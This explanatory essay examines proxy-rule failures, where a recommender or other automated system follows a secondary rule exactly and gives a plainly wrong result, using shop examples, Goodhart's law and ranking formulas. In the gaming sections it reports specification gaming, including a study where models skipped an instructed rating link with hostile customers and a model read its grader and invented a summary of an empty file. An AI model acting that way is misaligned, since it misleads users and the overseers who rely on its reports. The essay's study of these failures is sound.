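# Proxy-rule failures in automated systems: when a secondary rule is followed exactly and the result is plainly wrong

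## Main goals, secondary rules and proxies

Many automated systems have a main goal, which is what they are chiefly there to do, and secondary rules, which are instructions, weights or rewards that developers add to serve some further aim. A shop's search engine finds products, and it also favours the ones with a good profit margin. A chatbot answers questions, and it also keeps to a house style. Usually nobody notices the secondary rule. Occasionally, though, the system follows it exactly and produces a proxy-rule failure, a result so plainly wrong that an ordinary person who knows what the system is for would see the mistake at once.

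An online shop uses a recommender, a program that chooses which products each customer sees and in what order. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) describes recommenders as predicting which items are most relevant to a user and leaving the final choice to that user. The main goal of the shop's recommender is therefore to show customers what they want. But old stock is piling up in the warehouse, so the developer adds a secondary rule to promote items that sell slowly.

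The shop is invented, but real shops use rules like this. Maropost's *Merchandising use cases*, a guide for shops that use the company's search software, describes a merchant who bought a lot of patio furniture for the summer. The weather was bad, the furniture did not sell, and the merchant now pays to store it. The guide's remedy is a rule that moves products up the list according to how many are in stock and stops once stock falls below a minimum.

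### Purpose, proxy and rule

"Promote items that sell slowly" combines a purpose, a proxy and a rule. Treating the three as the same thing causes a good deal of confusion.

The purpose is the developer's aim in adopting the rule, which here is to clear stock without losing customers. A proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for something harder to measure. The shop cannot easily measure whether an item would sell if more people saw it, so the developer takes low recent sales as a sign that the item needs more exposure. The rule is the operation the software performs, which here is to raise such items in the list. The software contains the sales figures and the rule, but the purpose may exist only in the developer's head.

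The proxy does not always match the purpose. Low sales may mean that customers overlook an item, in which case exposure helps, or that they have seen it and do not want it this month (or ever). Maropost's own example does not quite fit the first case, since bad weather kept the furniture in the warehouse and a higher place in the list does not address that cause. Wix's *Goal*, a set of instructions for AI agents that help run online shops, directs them to products with few orders relative to stock. According to its notes, if a clearance sells less than a fifth of the starting stock, the discount may have been too small or the products may be "truly unsellable". The merchant cannot tell which from the ratio of orders to stock, and finds out by trying. A search for low sales can also miss items that the purpose covers. If the shop ordered far too many of a popular kettle, it has excess stock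 even though the kettle sells quickly.

Even when a proxy is right about an item, it doesn't determine what the rule should do with that item. Suppose the slow seller is a well-made lamp that customers would like but few have come across. "Raise it in the list" doesn't specify whose list, or for which searches. Maropost lets merchants apply the stock rule only to the search terms or collections they name, or storewide to every search and collection that has no rule of its own. Both versions use the same stock figure but can give very different lists. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* notes that promoting less popular items is riskier, but that a recommender can bring them to the right users. The rule alone doesn't specify who those users are. Wix chose a different rule for much the same purpose. Its agents propose discounts, deeper for more overstocked products, and don't change the ranking.

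A rule can do what it was built to do and still fail its purpose, because the purpose usually has a limit that the rule leaves out. The shop wants to clear stock *without losing customers*, but the rule "raise slow sellers" covers only clearing stock. Wix did write down one such limit, to protect the merchant's profit. A discount must leave the merchant a margin of at least 15 percent, and the agent must say so in every recommendation or else shrink the discount or drop the item. A limit that protects the customer's patience would be harder to write, because the product catalogue has no data on patience.

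The main goal also depends on proxies, because no shop can directly observe what its customers want. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that the industry widely judges accuracy by click-through rate, the share of displayed items that users click, because a click is often the first thing a user does. A recommender's relevance score, its estimate of how well an item suits a user's request, is therefore already a proxy, and the secondary rule adds another. Maropost's claim that merchants can push chosen items without sacrificing relevance for the shopper may hold when two items suit the shopper about equally well, but it is hard to believe in general. A list has only one top place, and an item that needs the rule to get there displaces one with a higher relevance score.

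### Why developers add secondary rules

Developers add these rules because the main goal leaves out other things they care about, most obviously money. The *Survey* points out that a recommender that favours appealing, low-priced items may seem ideal but keep the total value of sales too low for the business. Coveo's *Boost rules for slots*, a manual for its recommendation software, suggests rules that favour high-margin products, new arrivals, particular brands, items on promotion and products with high stock. A shop employee sets up such a rule in a web form by picking a product attribute, a value and a strength, and then publishes it. Nobody has to retrain the recommender, which probably explains much of the appeal.

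Stock rules also have some theoretical support. *Closing the Loop* (2025) models a firm that decides both how much of each product to order and which product to recommend. In a simplified version with two products, the firm does best to recommend a product more strongly when it has ordered more of it, which is close to what the shop's developer had in mind. But this holds only when one product has a large enough advantage over the other. The firm should then recommend only that product, because competing recommendations split the customer's attention. Otherwise, it should recommend neither. A blanket instruction to promote everything that sells slowly would apply even when no product has such an advantage.

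Secondary rules can also be added for fairness, sometimes for legal reasons. According to the US Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the federal housing department investigated Meta, the owner of Facebook, and charged it with discrimination; the case was settled in June 2022. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) describes the system Meta built as a result. Once enough people have seen a housing advertisement, the system compares their demographic make-up with that of everyone the advertiser had made eligible to see it, and works to narrow the gap for the rest of the campaign. By October 2023 Meta had extended the system to job and credit advertisements in the US. The system's purpose is fair access to housing and work, and its proxy is an estimate of race and ethnicity from a statistical method that uses surnames, geography and census figures. An outside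 reviewer verified that the system met the agreed metrics, but this is narrower than verifying that people had fair access.

Proxies can fail even for something as seemingly harmless as style. OpenAI trained a playful "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT using a reward signal, a score that makes some of a model's outputs more likely. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The creatures then appeared in answers to users who had never chosen the personality. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for goblins; the reward was meant as a proxy for playfulness.

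A shop may need to keep customers from reaching certain products for safety and legal compliance. Adobe's shop software lets merchants block restricted search terms, so that a search for them returns nothing. The block uses the words in the search box as a proxy for what the customer wants. Adobe advises merchants to check that the block does not also suppress legitimate searches containing similar text, and warns that customers can still reach the product through category pages, recommendations or a direct link.

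### What it means to optimise

To optimise is to search the available options for the one that does best on some score. Someone who compares flights and books the cheapest has optimised for price. A recommender computes a score for each item it could show and puts the highest first. It only has to sort the items, which requires no wishes or understanding. Training a language model is also optimisation, but the training program searches by making many small changes to the model's internal numbers, in whichever direction raises the reward.

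The search runs on the score somebody wrote down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expresses this in symbols. Each possible state of affairs *s* has a true value *G(s)*, which the decision-maker cares about, and a proxy value *M(s)*, which the decision-maker can measure. Because the decision-maker does not know enough to act on *G*, they pick a threshold *c* and allow only the states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*. Raising *c* makes the selection stricter, which is one way to optimise harder. Every allowed state has a high *M*, but how many also have a high *G* depends on how closely the two values are correlated among the allowed states. That correlation can differ from the correlation across all states.

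A system can follow a rule without optimising, although the two often occur together. The rule "Raise every item with low recent sales" makes a fixed change to the score of each item that qualifies, without searching for items with lower and lower sales. The recommender optimises when it then sorts the whole list by the adjusted scores. The developer may be optimising too, for instance by strengthening the rule each week to see how much old stock the shop can sell.

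### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks could not control inflation directly, so they set targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In an entry reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls being struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

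Goodhart stated his law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies the paper as the first to mention the law. Goodhart later called the line a humorous throwaway, based on limited observation without deeper analysis, and was surprised that people took it so seriously.

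Under Goodhart's law, a relationship between two quantities that held while people only observed it tends to fail when somebody uses one quantity to control the other. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the relationship need not have been a fluke, using the example of wedding rings. Suppose ring sales predict the number of births a year or so later, and a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and ring sales stop predicting births. The original pattern was real, but it depended on how people behaved before the restriction.

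The version most people know is later and shorter. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the spread of audits through British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on a similar line by Keith Hoskin from the year before. In the example of examinations, the more everyone expects good results, the less the results distinguish one student from another. Her sentence is about the worth of a measure, and it applies to any number people use to judge performance, whether or not anyone has studied its statistics. It is also more categorical, since it lacks Goodhart's qualifier "will tend to". Goodhart's caution looks better supported. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), John, Caldwell and colleagues looked for a common mechanism behind Goodhart's law and its relatives,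 and noted that the proxy and the goal often diverge only in part.

Both wordings describe a good measure that got worse when people put pressure on it. They do not cover a proxy that was poor from the start, however bad its results. Whether they apply to the shop therefore depends on whether slow sales were ever a good sign that an item needs exposure, and that depends on why particular items sell slowly.

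### Sun cream for a customer who wants an umbrella

In a wet week in autumn, a customer searches the shop's website for an umbrella. A bottle of sun cream appears at the top of the page, above every umbrella the shop has.

The developer looks for a bug to explain the wrong result but finds no malfunction. The sales figures correctly show that hardly anyone has bought sun cream for weeks. The recommender follows its rule to raise items that sell slowly, so it raises sun cream. It then correctly sorts the list by the adjusted scores, as it does for every customer.

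## What it means to follow a rule exactly and still be plainly wrong

The sun cream result is a proxy-rule failure because it meets four conditions. The rule is secondary to the recommender's main goal. The recommender followed the rule exactly. The result is plainly wrong to anyone looking for an umbrella. It also does not serve the rule's own purpose, because showing sun cream to people who are getting rained on does not clear the stock from the warehouse.

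A bad result that misses one of these conditions is a different kind of problem, and it usually needs a different remedy.

### Bad results that miss one condition

Sometimes the rule that produces an absurd result is the system's main goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a task in which a robotic arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the system according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised that face but plainly did not stack the blocks. The designers had described the main goal badly, and because the reward was the system's entire task, they had no secondary rule to remove or limit.

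Sometimes the software breaks the rule. RepricerExpress adjusts sellers' prices on Amazon to keep them competitive. According to Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?*, it should never price an item below the seller's minimum. But for an hour on the evening of 12 December 2014, it priced some goods at a penny. One video game retailer shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). The company told its clients that the problem was in its software, but days later it still had not explained the fault. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell for a penny on Amazon* (2014) described a self-reinforcing loop that drove prices down. Even if that is right, the sellers' minimum should have stopped the fall, so the rule was sound and the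 software needed repair.

A result can also be bad without being plainly wrong. Suppose the shop's rule had put a brown umbrella at the top of the page after customers had seen it for weeks and chosen the blue one instead. More exposure will not sell it, so the rule has displaced a better umbrella without serving its purpose. But the customer asked for an umbrella and sees one, so the developer would find the loss only by comparing sales with and without the rule.

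Finally, an absurd result may be what the rule's owner wanted. The US Federal Trade Commission has sued Amazon, and Vice's *Amazon execs intentionally made site shittier to rake in more profit* quotes the complaint on an advertisement for buck urine, which appeared in the first sponsored slot when customers searched for "water bottles". The complaint alleges that Jeff Bezos told executives to accept more "defects", the company's name for irrelevant advertisements, because the extra advertising brought in billions of dollars. Amazon disputes this. If the allegation is true, the advertising rule worked as its owner intended, and the harm to customers was not a failure of the rule. But Marketing Dive reports from the same complaint that Amazon eventually built a "cost of defect" into its advertising auction to improve revenue. This suggests that some of the irrelevant advertisements were losing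 money, and those would be proxy-rule failures even when judged by the rule's own purpose.

The brown umbrella and the sun cream also differ in whether the bad result was avoidable. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) compares an oven that scorches the kitchen floor with a car that pollutes the air. Both do their job but have a bad side effect. According to the paper, only the oven malfunctions, because other ovens cook just as well without burning the floor, whereas a petrol car cannot run without fumes. The brown umbrella is like the fumes, because any rule that moves items up for reasons other than relevance will sometimes put a slightly worse one first. The sun cream is like the scorched floor, because the developer could have promoted slow sellers only among the products that suit the search.

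### Which specification the software has to follow

Floridi and colleagues also argue, more broadly, that software hardly ever malfunctions, strictly speaking. This challenges the idea of carrying out a rule "as specified". Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies *x* and *y* but mistakenly writes one that adds them. The program and every copy of it add perfectly. In their view, the designer made the error, and the program did exactly what its design called for.

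"As specified" has to refer to the rule as the developer would state it before anyone turns it into code. If it referred to the code, nearly every bug would count as a rule followed exactly, including the penny prices. A program that adds *x* and *y* does not follow the rule "multiply *x* and *y*", but the shop's program does follow its rule, which is to raise items that sell slowly.

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues say a service fails if it does not comply with its specification or if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. An engineer can therefore call the sun cream case a failure without finding a bug.

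In practice the specification may be hard to find. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) argue that the view that every software failure comes from broken hardware or a design error assumes software engineers have more control than they do. Modern programs are too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and other programs are involved in running them. A shop's search page may combine a supplier's recommender, a merchant's rules and a catalogue that staff fill in by hand. When something absurd appears on the page, there may be no single document that settles whether the software did as it should.

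### Wrong facts, tampering and gaming

A language model can also be plainly wrong without a secondary rule causing the error. A shop's chatbot that gives a customer the wrong closing time, for example, has made a factual error. The simplest way to check whether a secondary rule caused an error is to remove the rule and try again. This moves the sun cream back down the list but doesn't correct the closing time. The goblins in ChatGPT's answers are more like the sun cream, because OpenAI's reward for playfulness had made them more likely.

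Outsiders can produce absurd results on purpose. In December 2002, Amazon's page for a spiritual guide by the television preacher Pat Robertson recommended a gay sex manual, under a heading about what other customers had shopped for. Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!* explains that Amazon built such lists automatically from what visitors looked at and bought. After investigating, Amazon said the link did not reflect hundreds of customers visiting both items. Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* concluded that somebody had tampered with the recommendations. That seems likely, although Amazon's statement did not quite say so.

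Tampering of this kind can look like a rule followed exactly. But if a supplier fakes the shop's sales figures so that a popular kettle seems to sell slowly, the software raises an item that does not sell slowly, which breaks the rule as the developer stated it. The remedy is to protect the figures. In the sun cream case, the sales figures were genuine and nobody was working against the shop.

Specification gaming is harder to separate from proxy-rule failure. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Read broadly, that definition includes the sun cream case. But nearly all their examples involve a learning system that tries many behaviours, keeps those that score well, and ends up with one its designers did not foresee. The shop's recommender did not find a new behaviour this way, and its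 developer could have worked out on paper, from the rule and the sales figures, that sun cream would rise in autumn.

A better sorting program would still put the sun cream in exactly the same place, and improving a system can even make the result worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a small error in the specification, where a poorer algorithm would have produced a result closer to what the designer wanted.

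Another difference is that gaming can involve breaking an instruction, whereas the recommender reached its absurd result by following one. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count a language model's action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. In one of their eight test settings, a customer-service model is instructed to send customers a link for rating the conversation once it ends. The researchers measured how much more often the model left out the link when the customer was belligerent than when the customer was friendly. A model that does this gets better ratings by breaking its instruction.

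Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewarded successful reasoning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent.

Readers often cannot tell from the wrong output alone which kind of problem produced it. In another of the eight settings, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article, but the file that should have contained it was empty. The model read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary. Someone who saw only that summary would take it for an ordinary factual error.

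Some cases are both gaming and proxy-rule failures. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the designers wanted a system to finish the race as quickly as possible. To help it learn, they added a smaller reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. This is a proxy-rule failure because the system collected a secondary reward exactly as specified, but anyone could see that the boat wasn't racing, and the circling didn't help it reach the finish, as the reward was meant to do. It is also gaming because the learning system found the trick by itself.

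### Planet of the Apes at Walmart.com

In January 2006 Walmart.com sold a boxed DVD set called "Planet of the Apes: The Complete TV Series". The "Similar Items" section of its page listed four films about Black Americans: Martin Luther King, the actress Dorothy Dandridge, the boxer Jack Johnson and the singer Tina Turner. A blog posted the page on 5 January, and Wal-Mart apologised the same day.

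Wal-Mart blamed the software in a statement reproduced in UFCW's *WakeUpWalMart.com's statement on racist recommendations made on Wal-Mart website* (2006). It said that "mapping", its term for the process that linked one film to others, "does not work correctly" and was producing "seemingly random combinations of titles". As evidence, it pointed out that the site had also linked films such as *Home Alone* to African American-themed DVDs. The company shut down its entire film recommendation system.

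The following week Wal-Mart gave a different explanation. The Skanner News (2006) carried an Associated Press interview with Carter Cast, who ran the online shop. Staff at Walmart.com assigned films by hand to groups such as science fiction or African American culture, and the software then linked films that shared a group. A manager had bundled the King DVD with the three other films to promote it before the previous year's holiday in King's honour, and had put the bundle in a group for boxed DVD sets. That linked the four films to more than 260 sets, including a Hitchcock collection and a special edition of *Doctor Zhivago*.

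On the first account, Walmart.com had a software fault that made the mapping process link films more or less at random instead of linking similar ones. On the second, the software did what the company had built it to do with the groups that staff gave it. Avižienis and colleagues would call the page a service failure either way, because customers did not get a list of similar items. But the page can be a proxy-rule failure only on the second account, because on the first the software malfunctioned in the narrower sense of departing from its rule.

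The second account is more convincing. The Mail & Guardian's *Wal-Mart 'heartsick' after website glitch* (2006) reports that a documentary about surfers linked to the same list of fantasy films as the King film. Random links would be unlikely to give two unrelated films the same list, but a shared group would easily do so. Cast's explanation does not obviously cover every odd link, since *Home Alone* does not sound like a boxed set, but Cast also said that the manager had put the King DVD in several groups, which may account for the rest. Both explanations came from the company, which had good reason to find an innocent one.

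If Cast was right, the case meets all four conditions. The instruction to promote the King DVD was secondary, because the list was meant to help shoppers find similar films. The software carried out the instruction, and the result was plainly wrong. It also did nothing for the manager's purpose, because the holiday the DVD was being promoted for had passed a year earlier. When the links came to light, Wal-Mart took down every film recommendation on the site, less than two weeks before the next King holiday.

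The software followed its rule exactly, even though the manager chose badly. Cast thought the DVD should have stayed in one group, such as African American culture. But the group a manager picks is part of the instruction to the software, just as "sells slowly" is part of the developer's instruction. We should expect to find a badly chosen instruction behind a proxy-rule failure. This one was over-inclusive because it covered films that its purpose gave no reason to cover.

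Walmart.com did use a proxy: it treated membership of the same group as a sign that two films were similar. That is reasonable for science fiction, but "boxed sets" describes the packaging. But nobody was optimising this proxy. On Cast's account, the software did not score possible links and choose the best, or adjust them to raise sales. The manager made one change by hand to give a DVD more exposure, and then apparently left it alone. Goodhart's law does not fit either, because it describes a relationship that collapses under pressure, and packaging had never been a good guide to what a film was about. A proxy-rule failure therefore requires a proxy, but the proxy does not have to be heavily optimised.

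Amazon revised an explanation in much the same way three years later, in 2009, after tens of thousands of books, many on gay and lesbian subjects, lost their sales rankings. CBS News' *Amazon Asked* reports that Amazon first called the problem a "glitch" and a day later a "cataloging error". The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon expands on book glitch* reports that the error removed 57,310 titles from the site's main search, in categories that included health and reproductive medicine. In both cases the company's first explanation suggested broken software and its second pointed to how somebody had classified the products, so an early report of a "glitch" is weak evidence that the software departed from its rule.

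### Plainly wrong to whom

A shopper who knew the racist comparison of Black people to apes would have seen an insult on the Walmart.com page. Even a shopper who didn't know it would have seen that a film about King is not similar to a science fiction series. Either judgement is enough to make the result plainly wrong, and neither requires any knowledge of groups or mapping.

To judge whether a result is plainly wrong, a person needs to know what the system is for and what its user would know. Someone who searches for an umbrella in July might want shade on the beach, which would make sun cream a sensible result, but it isn't sensible in a wet week in autumn. The person judging doesn't need to know about the promotion rule, which explains why the sun cream appeared but doesn't make it more useful to the customer.

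A surprising result is not necessarily a wrong one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which astonished human experts and proved pivotal in the game. They place it on the same spectrum of unexpected solutions as the flipped Lego block, and admit that they have no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones. An ordinary person would be a poor judge of that move but is a good judge of a shop's search page, because the page exists to suit people like them.

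Some mistakes are obvious only to people with particular knowledge. In the same month as the Wal-Mart affair, Amazon's page for an Orthodox Haggadah, the text that Jews read at the Passover meal, recommended a Haggadah for "messianic" Jews, who accept Jesus as the messiah. St. Louis Jewish Light's *Amazon pulls 'messianic Haggadah' link* (2006) quotes a Conservative rabbi, Jerome Epstein, who said that messianic Jews only "pretend to be Jews". Amazon explained that the same customers had bought both books, and removed the link. Many of the page's likely readers would have seen the problem immediately, but most other people would have seen two similar books. The link was therefore not plainly wrong by the standard of the ordinary person, even though it was offensive to many of those likely readers.

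In other cases people share the knowledge and still disagree. In 2006 customers who typed "abortion" into Amazon's search box saw the question "Did you mean adoption?" Consumerist's *Amazon Recommends Adoption Over Abortion* (2006) quotes a man who took this as "an editorial position". Amazon replied that the question was automatic. The two words have similar spellings, and many customers who had searched for one had also searched for the other. The question was mistaken as spelling advice, since the customer had spelled the word correctly. But people objected to the apparent political message, and they could not all be expected to agree about that. *Needles in the Haystack*, a chapter that discusses the episode, says that only humans can judge whether search results in general "seem right". A result that informed people still disagree about may be harmful or unfair, but it is not *plainly*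 wrong.

### Absurd pages and slow harm

Other harm is not visible in any single result. Prerna Juneja and Tanushree Mitra, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), audited Amazon for vaccine misinformation. They found that accounts that had acted on misleading products were recommended more misinformation than accounts that had acted on neutral or debunking ones. Clicking on a misleading product led to more misinformation on the homepage than showing an intention to buy one did.

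An Amazon customer could not have discovered this by looking at a single page. Someone who clicks on an anti-vaccine book and is then shown another would notice nothing odd, because the two books are similar. The pattern appears only when somebody compares accounts with different histories. It may well do more harm than one ridiculous search result, but the pattern is not a proxy-rule failure, because no single output is plainly wrong.

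An absurd page is much easier to expose, since anyone who sees it has all the evidence they need. For example, a second blog had the story of the Walmart.com page two minutes after the first, according to CorpWatch's *Wal-Mart Web Site Makes Racial Connections*, and more than a hundred comments followed within hours. Wal-Mart removed the links that evening.

Cast said the links might have been there for a year. Even an obvious mistake goes unnoticed until someone looks at it. Linking four films to more than 260 boxed sets produced over a thousand pairs, most of them merely odd. The shop sold 25,000 DVDs, and Cast put the number of possible combinations in the millions, far too many for staff to check. The software could not pick out the bad pairs either, because every pair followed its rule. Shoppers who saw the page may have ignored the links or left the site without complaining. Wal-Mart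 found out when a reporter called to ask about them.

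## How a secondary rule enters a ranking

The umbrella shop's developer cannot check every page by hand either, so it matters a lot how the rule about slow sellers enters the ranking. "Promote items that sell slowly" doesn't specify this. The developer can add points to a slow seller's score, use slowness only to break ties between equally relevant items, reserve part of the page for slow sellers, or pin chosen items to the top. Commercial software offers all of these designs. Each can put sun cream in front of a customer who wants an umbrella, but under different conditions.

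### An added weight

The simplest way to combine the two considerations is to add them:

score = *r* + λ*s*

Here *r* is the item's relevance score and *s* is how slowly it sells, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much slowness counts relative to relevance. At λ = 0.2, an item with *s* = 1 gains as much as it would from 0.2 of extra relevance.

Suppose the shop could show four products to the customer who searched for an umbrella. The last four columns give each product's score under different settings.

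| Product | *r* | *s* | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 0.2, with *s* out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella A | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 2.92 |
| Umbrella B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 6.90 |
| Rain hat | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.60 | 10.60 |
| Sun cream | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 2.01 | 19.65 |

Without the rule, umbrella A ranks first. At λ = 0.2, umbrella B moves ahead of it and the rest of the ranking stays the same, as the developer intended. The customer loses almost nothing and sees the slower-selling umbrella first.

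A slower-selling item overtakes a more relevant one once λ exceeds the gap in relevance divided by the gap in slowness. For the two umbrellas, this threshold is 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1. For sun cream and umbrella B, it is 0.85 / 0.68, or 1.25, so sun cream comes first when λ is above 1.25.

The list is already bad at λ = 1, where the customer's best match comes last: the order is umbrella B, the hat, sun cream, and then umbrella A. A developer who checked only the top result would see an umbrella and might conclude that the weight was safe.

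The weight does guarantee that, as long as *s* stays between 0 and 1, no item can overtake another whose relevance is more than λ higher. Shopify, which runs software for online shops, builds a similar limit into the measure it uses to judge search results. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes a measure that takes a language model's grade of each product's relevance, from 0 to 3, and adds a score of at most 1 for things like ratings, popularity and the shop's sales. A product can make up at most one grade of relevance this way, so an irrelevant product can never catch a perfect match. On the umbrella shop's scale, one grade out of three corresponds to a λ of about 0.33.

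Amazon Personalize, a recommendation service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lets developers pick one numerical column of the catalogue, such as price, and set its weight to off, low, medium or high. According to AWS's *Optimizing a solution for an additional objective*, medium places "equal emphasis" on the objective and on relevance. If that meant adding the two with equal weight, it would be λ = 1 in the umbrella shop, which is less moderate than the name suggests. AWS warns that recommending only expensive items could make the list less relevant and reduce purchases.

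When no slow seller suits the customer, a low weight does little harm, because the umbrellas are relevant enough to still rank above the slow sellers. But no Personalize setting turns the objective off for irrelevant items, so a high weight still promotes whatever has the highest value in the chosen column.

AWS's *Optimize personalized recommendations for a business metric of your choice* demonstrates the settings on an invented streaming service that pays a royalty each time someone watches a film. For one randomly selected user, the royalties on the 25 recommended films totaled 59 cents with the objective off, 40 cents on low and 20 cents on high. *Kazaam*, which cost the service nothing, rose from fourth to first.

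Relevance across all users rose slightly over the first 10 or 25 places but fell in the first five, where customers look first. The share of relevant films in those five places dropped from 3.4 percent with the objective off to 2.7 percent with it on high. The low setting also scored slightly worse than off on AWS's own measure of how well the list met the business objective (0.141 against 0.149). These are small differences in a single demonstration, but they are a reason not to assume that the low setting will produce a small amount of the intended effect.

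### Errors of scale and sign

Suppose a colleague enters slowness on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. The weight is still 0.2, but it now has the effect of λ = 20. In the last column of the table, sun cream comes first and the whole list is in reverse order of relevance.

Whether this counts as a proxy-rule failure depends on what the developer specified, although the customer sees the same sun cream in either case. If the specification was "add 0.2 times slowness, measured from 0 to 1", the software did not follow it, and somebody needs to correct the data. If it was only "add 0.2 times slowness", the software followed the rule exactly.

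Personalize guards against this error. According to AWS, it rescales the chosen column so that the lowest value becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and the rest fall proportionally in between. But this lets one extreme item distort the rest. Suppose the shop measures slowness in days since the last sale: 10 for umbrella A, 30 for umbrella B, and 1,000 for a garden gnome. If the shop's fastest seller is at 0 days, the umbrellas' slowness shrinks to 0.01 and 0.03, and at λ = 0.2 umbrella A stays ahead. The rule has stopped working for nearly the whole catalogue, and probably nobody will notice, because every page looks sensible.

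The sign can also be wrong. Personalize always favours larger values, so in the royalty demonstration AWS had to multiply the royalties by −1 to avoid promoting the most expensive films. A developer at the umbrella shop who entered weekly sales instead of slowness would promote the best sellers. This mistake could go unnoticed for a long time, because a page full of popular umbrellas looks normal.

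A weight can also become too large because several rules apply to the same item. Sun cream in autumn might qualify as a slow seller, as a product with high stock and as one with a good margin. If the shop had a rule for each at λ = 0.5, and each of the four products scored about the same on all three, no single rule would bring sun cream to the top, but together they would amount to λ = 1.5, which would. Google Cloud's search software for shops lets merchants choose how overlapping boosts combine, according to its guide *Boost results*. By default, only the largest boost counts. Google Cloud tells merchants who add the boosts up to check for overlapping rules.

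Google Cloud also applies a boost by multiplying the relevance score, which is much safer. If the umbrella shop scored items as *r* × (1 + λ*s*), sun cream would stay in last place at every λ, because multiplying a relevance of 0.05 leaves it small compared with the others. The hat would overtake both umbrellas only above λ = 10. Even with the scale mistake, the hat would come first, not the sun cream. The drawback is that any boost does little for an item whose relevance score is wrongly low.

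### A tie-breaker

A tie-breaker looks safer still, since it uses slowness only when results are equally relevant. Algolia's *Custom ranking* describes a search engine that works this way. The engine first ranks products by how well they match the query, using criteria such as spelling and how close together the words appear. It then uses business figures chosen by the merchant to order only the products that are still tied.

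In the umbrella shop, all four relevance scores differ, so a tie-breaker changes nothing. Sun cream stays last however slowly it sells, but the slower-selling umbrella doesn't move up either, because 0.92 and 0.90 are not a tie.

The developer might round the scores to create ties. Rounded to one decimal place, both umbrellas score 0.9, and umbrella B goes first as intended. Rounded to a whole number, the umbrellas and the hat all score 1, and the hat comes first because it sells slowest of the three. The size of the rounding step has the same effect as λ in a weighted score, and the developer can set it wrong in the same way.

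When a secondary rule breaks a tie, even a tiny difference decides the order. Algolia gives the example of two blog articles with 1,000 and 1,003 views, where the engine ranks the article with 1,003 views first. The company advises merchants to round such figures so that trivial differences do not affect the ranking.

The tie-breaker alone determines the order of results when relevance scores are missing or identical. This happens whenever a customer opens a search page without typing anything. A reply in *Results ranking on empty query*, a thread on the forum of the search company Elastic, explains that an empty query matches every document equally, so each gets a score of 1.0. For an empty query, Algolia ranks results directly by the merchant's business figures.

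A new customer on the shop's home page is in much the same position, because the recommender has no data on them and may give every product the same relevance score. The order is then sun cream, hat, umbrella B, umbrella A. An added weight produces the same list at any λ above zero, even the cautious setting of 0.2, because every product has the same *r* and only slowness separates them.

Sun cream on a home page in autumn is odd but perhaps not plainly wrong, since the customer has not asked for anything. But if relevance scoring fails during a search for an umbrella, the system shows the same list to a customer who has asked for something specific.

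The secondary rule therefore has the strongest effect on the customers the shop knows least about, who may also be the easiest to lose. *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (2023) recommends not boosting new items for new or inactive users. Early guesses about who will like a new item are often wrong, so it is better to test them on regular users. The same argument applies to boosting slow sellers.

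### A reserved share of slots

With an added weight or a tie-breaker, a slow seller still has to compete with the umbrellas. A reserved share sets aside part of the page for promoted items, so they don't compete with other products for those places. AWS's *Promoting items in real-time recommendations* describes a second feature of Personalize that lets the developer set the percentage of recommended items that must come from a promotion. A streaming service could, for example, require that half of its recommendations be its own programmes.

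A filter selects items by attributes such as category or creation date. The guide's example filters do not test whether an item suits the user. If too few items pass the filter, Personalize includes as many as it can. This helps a shop that has run out of slow sellers, but not one whose slow sellers are all unsuitable.

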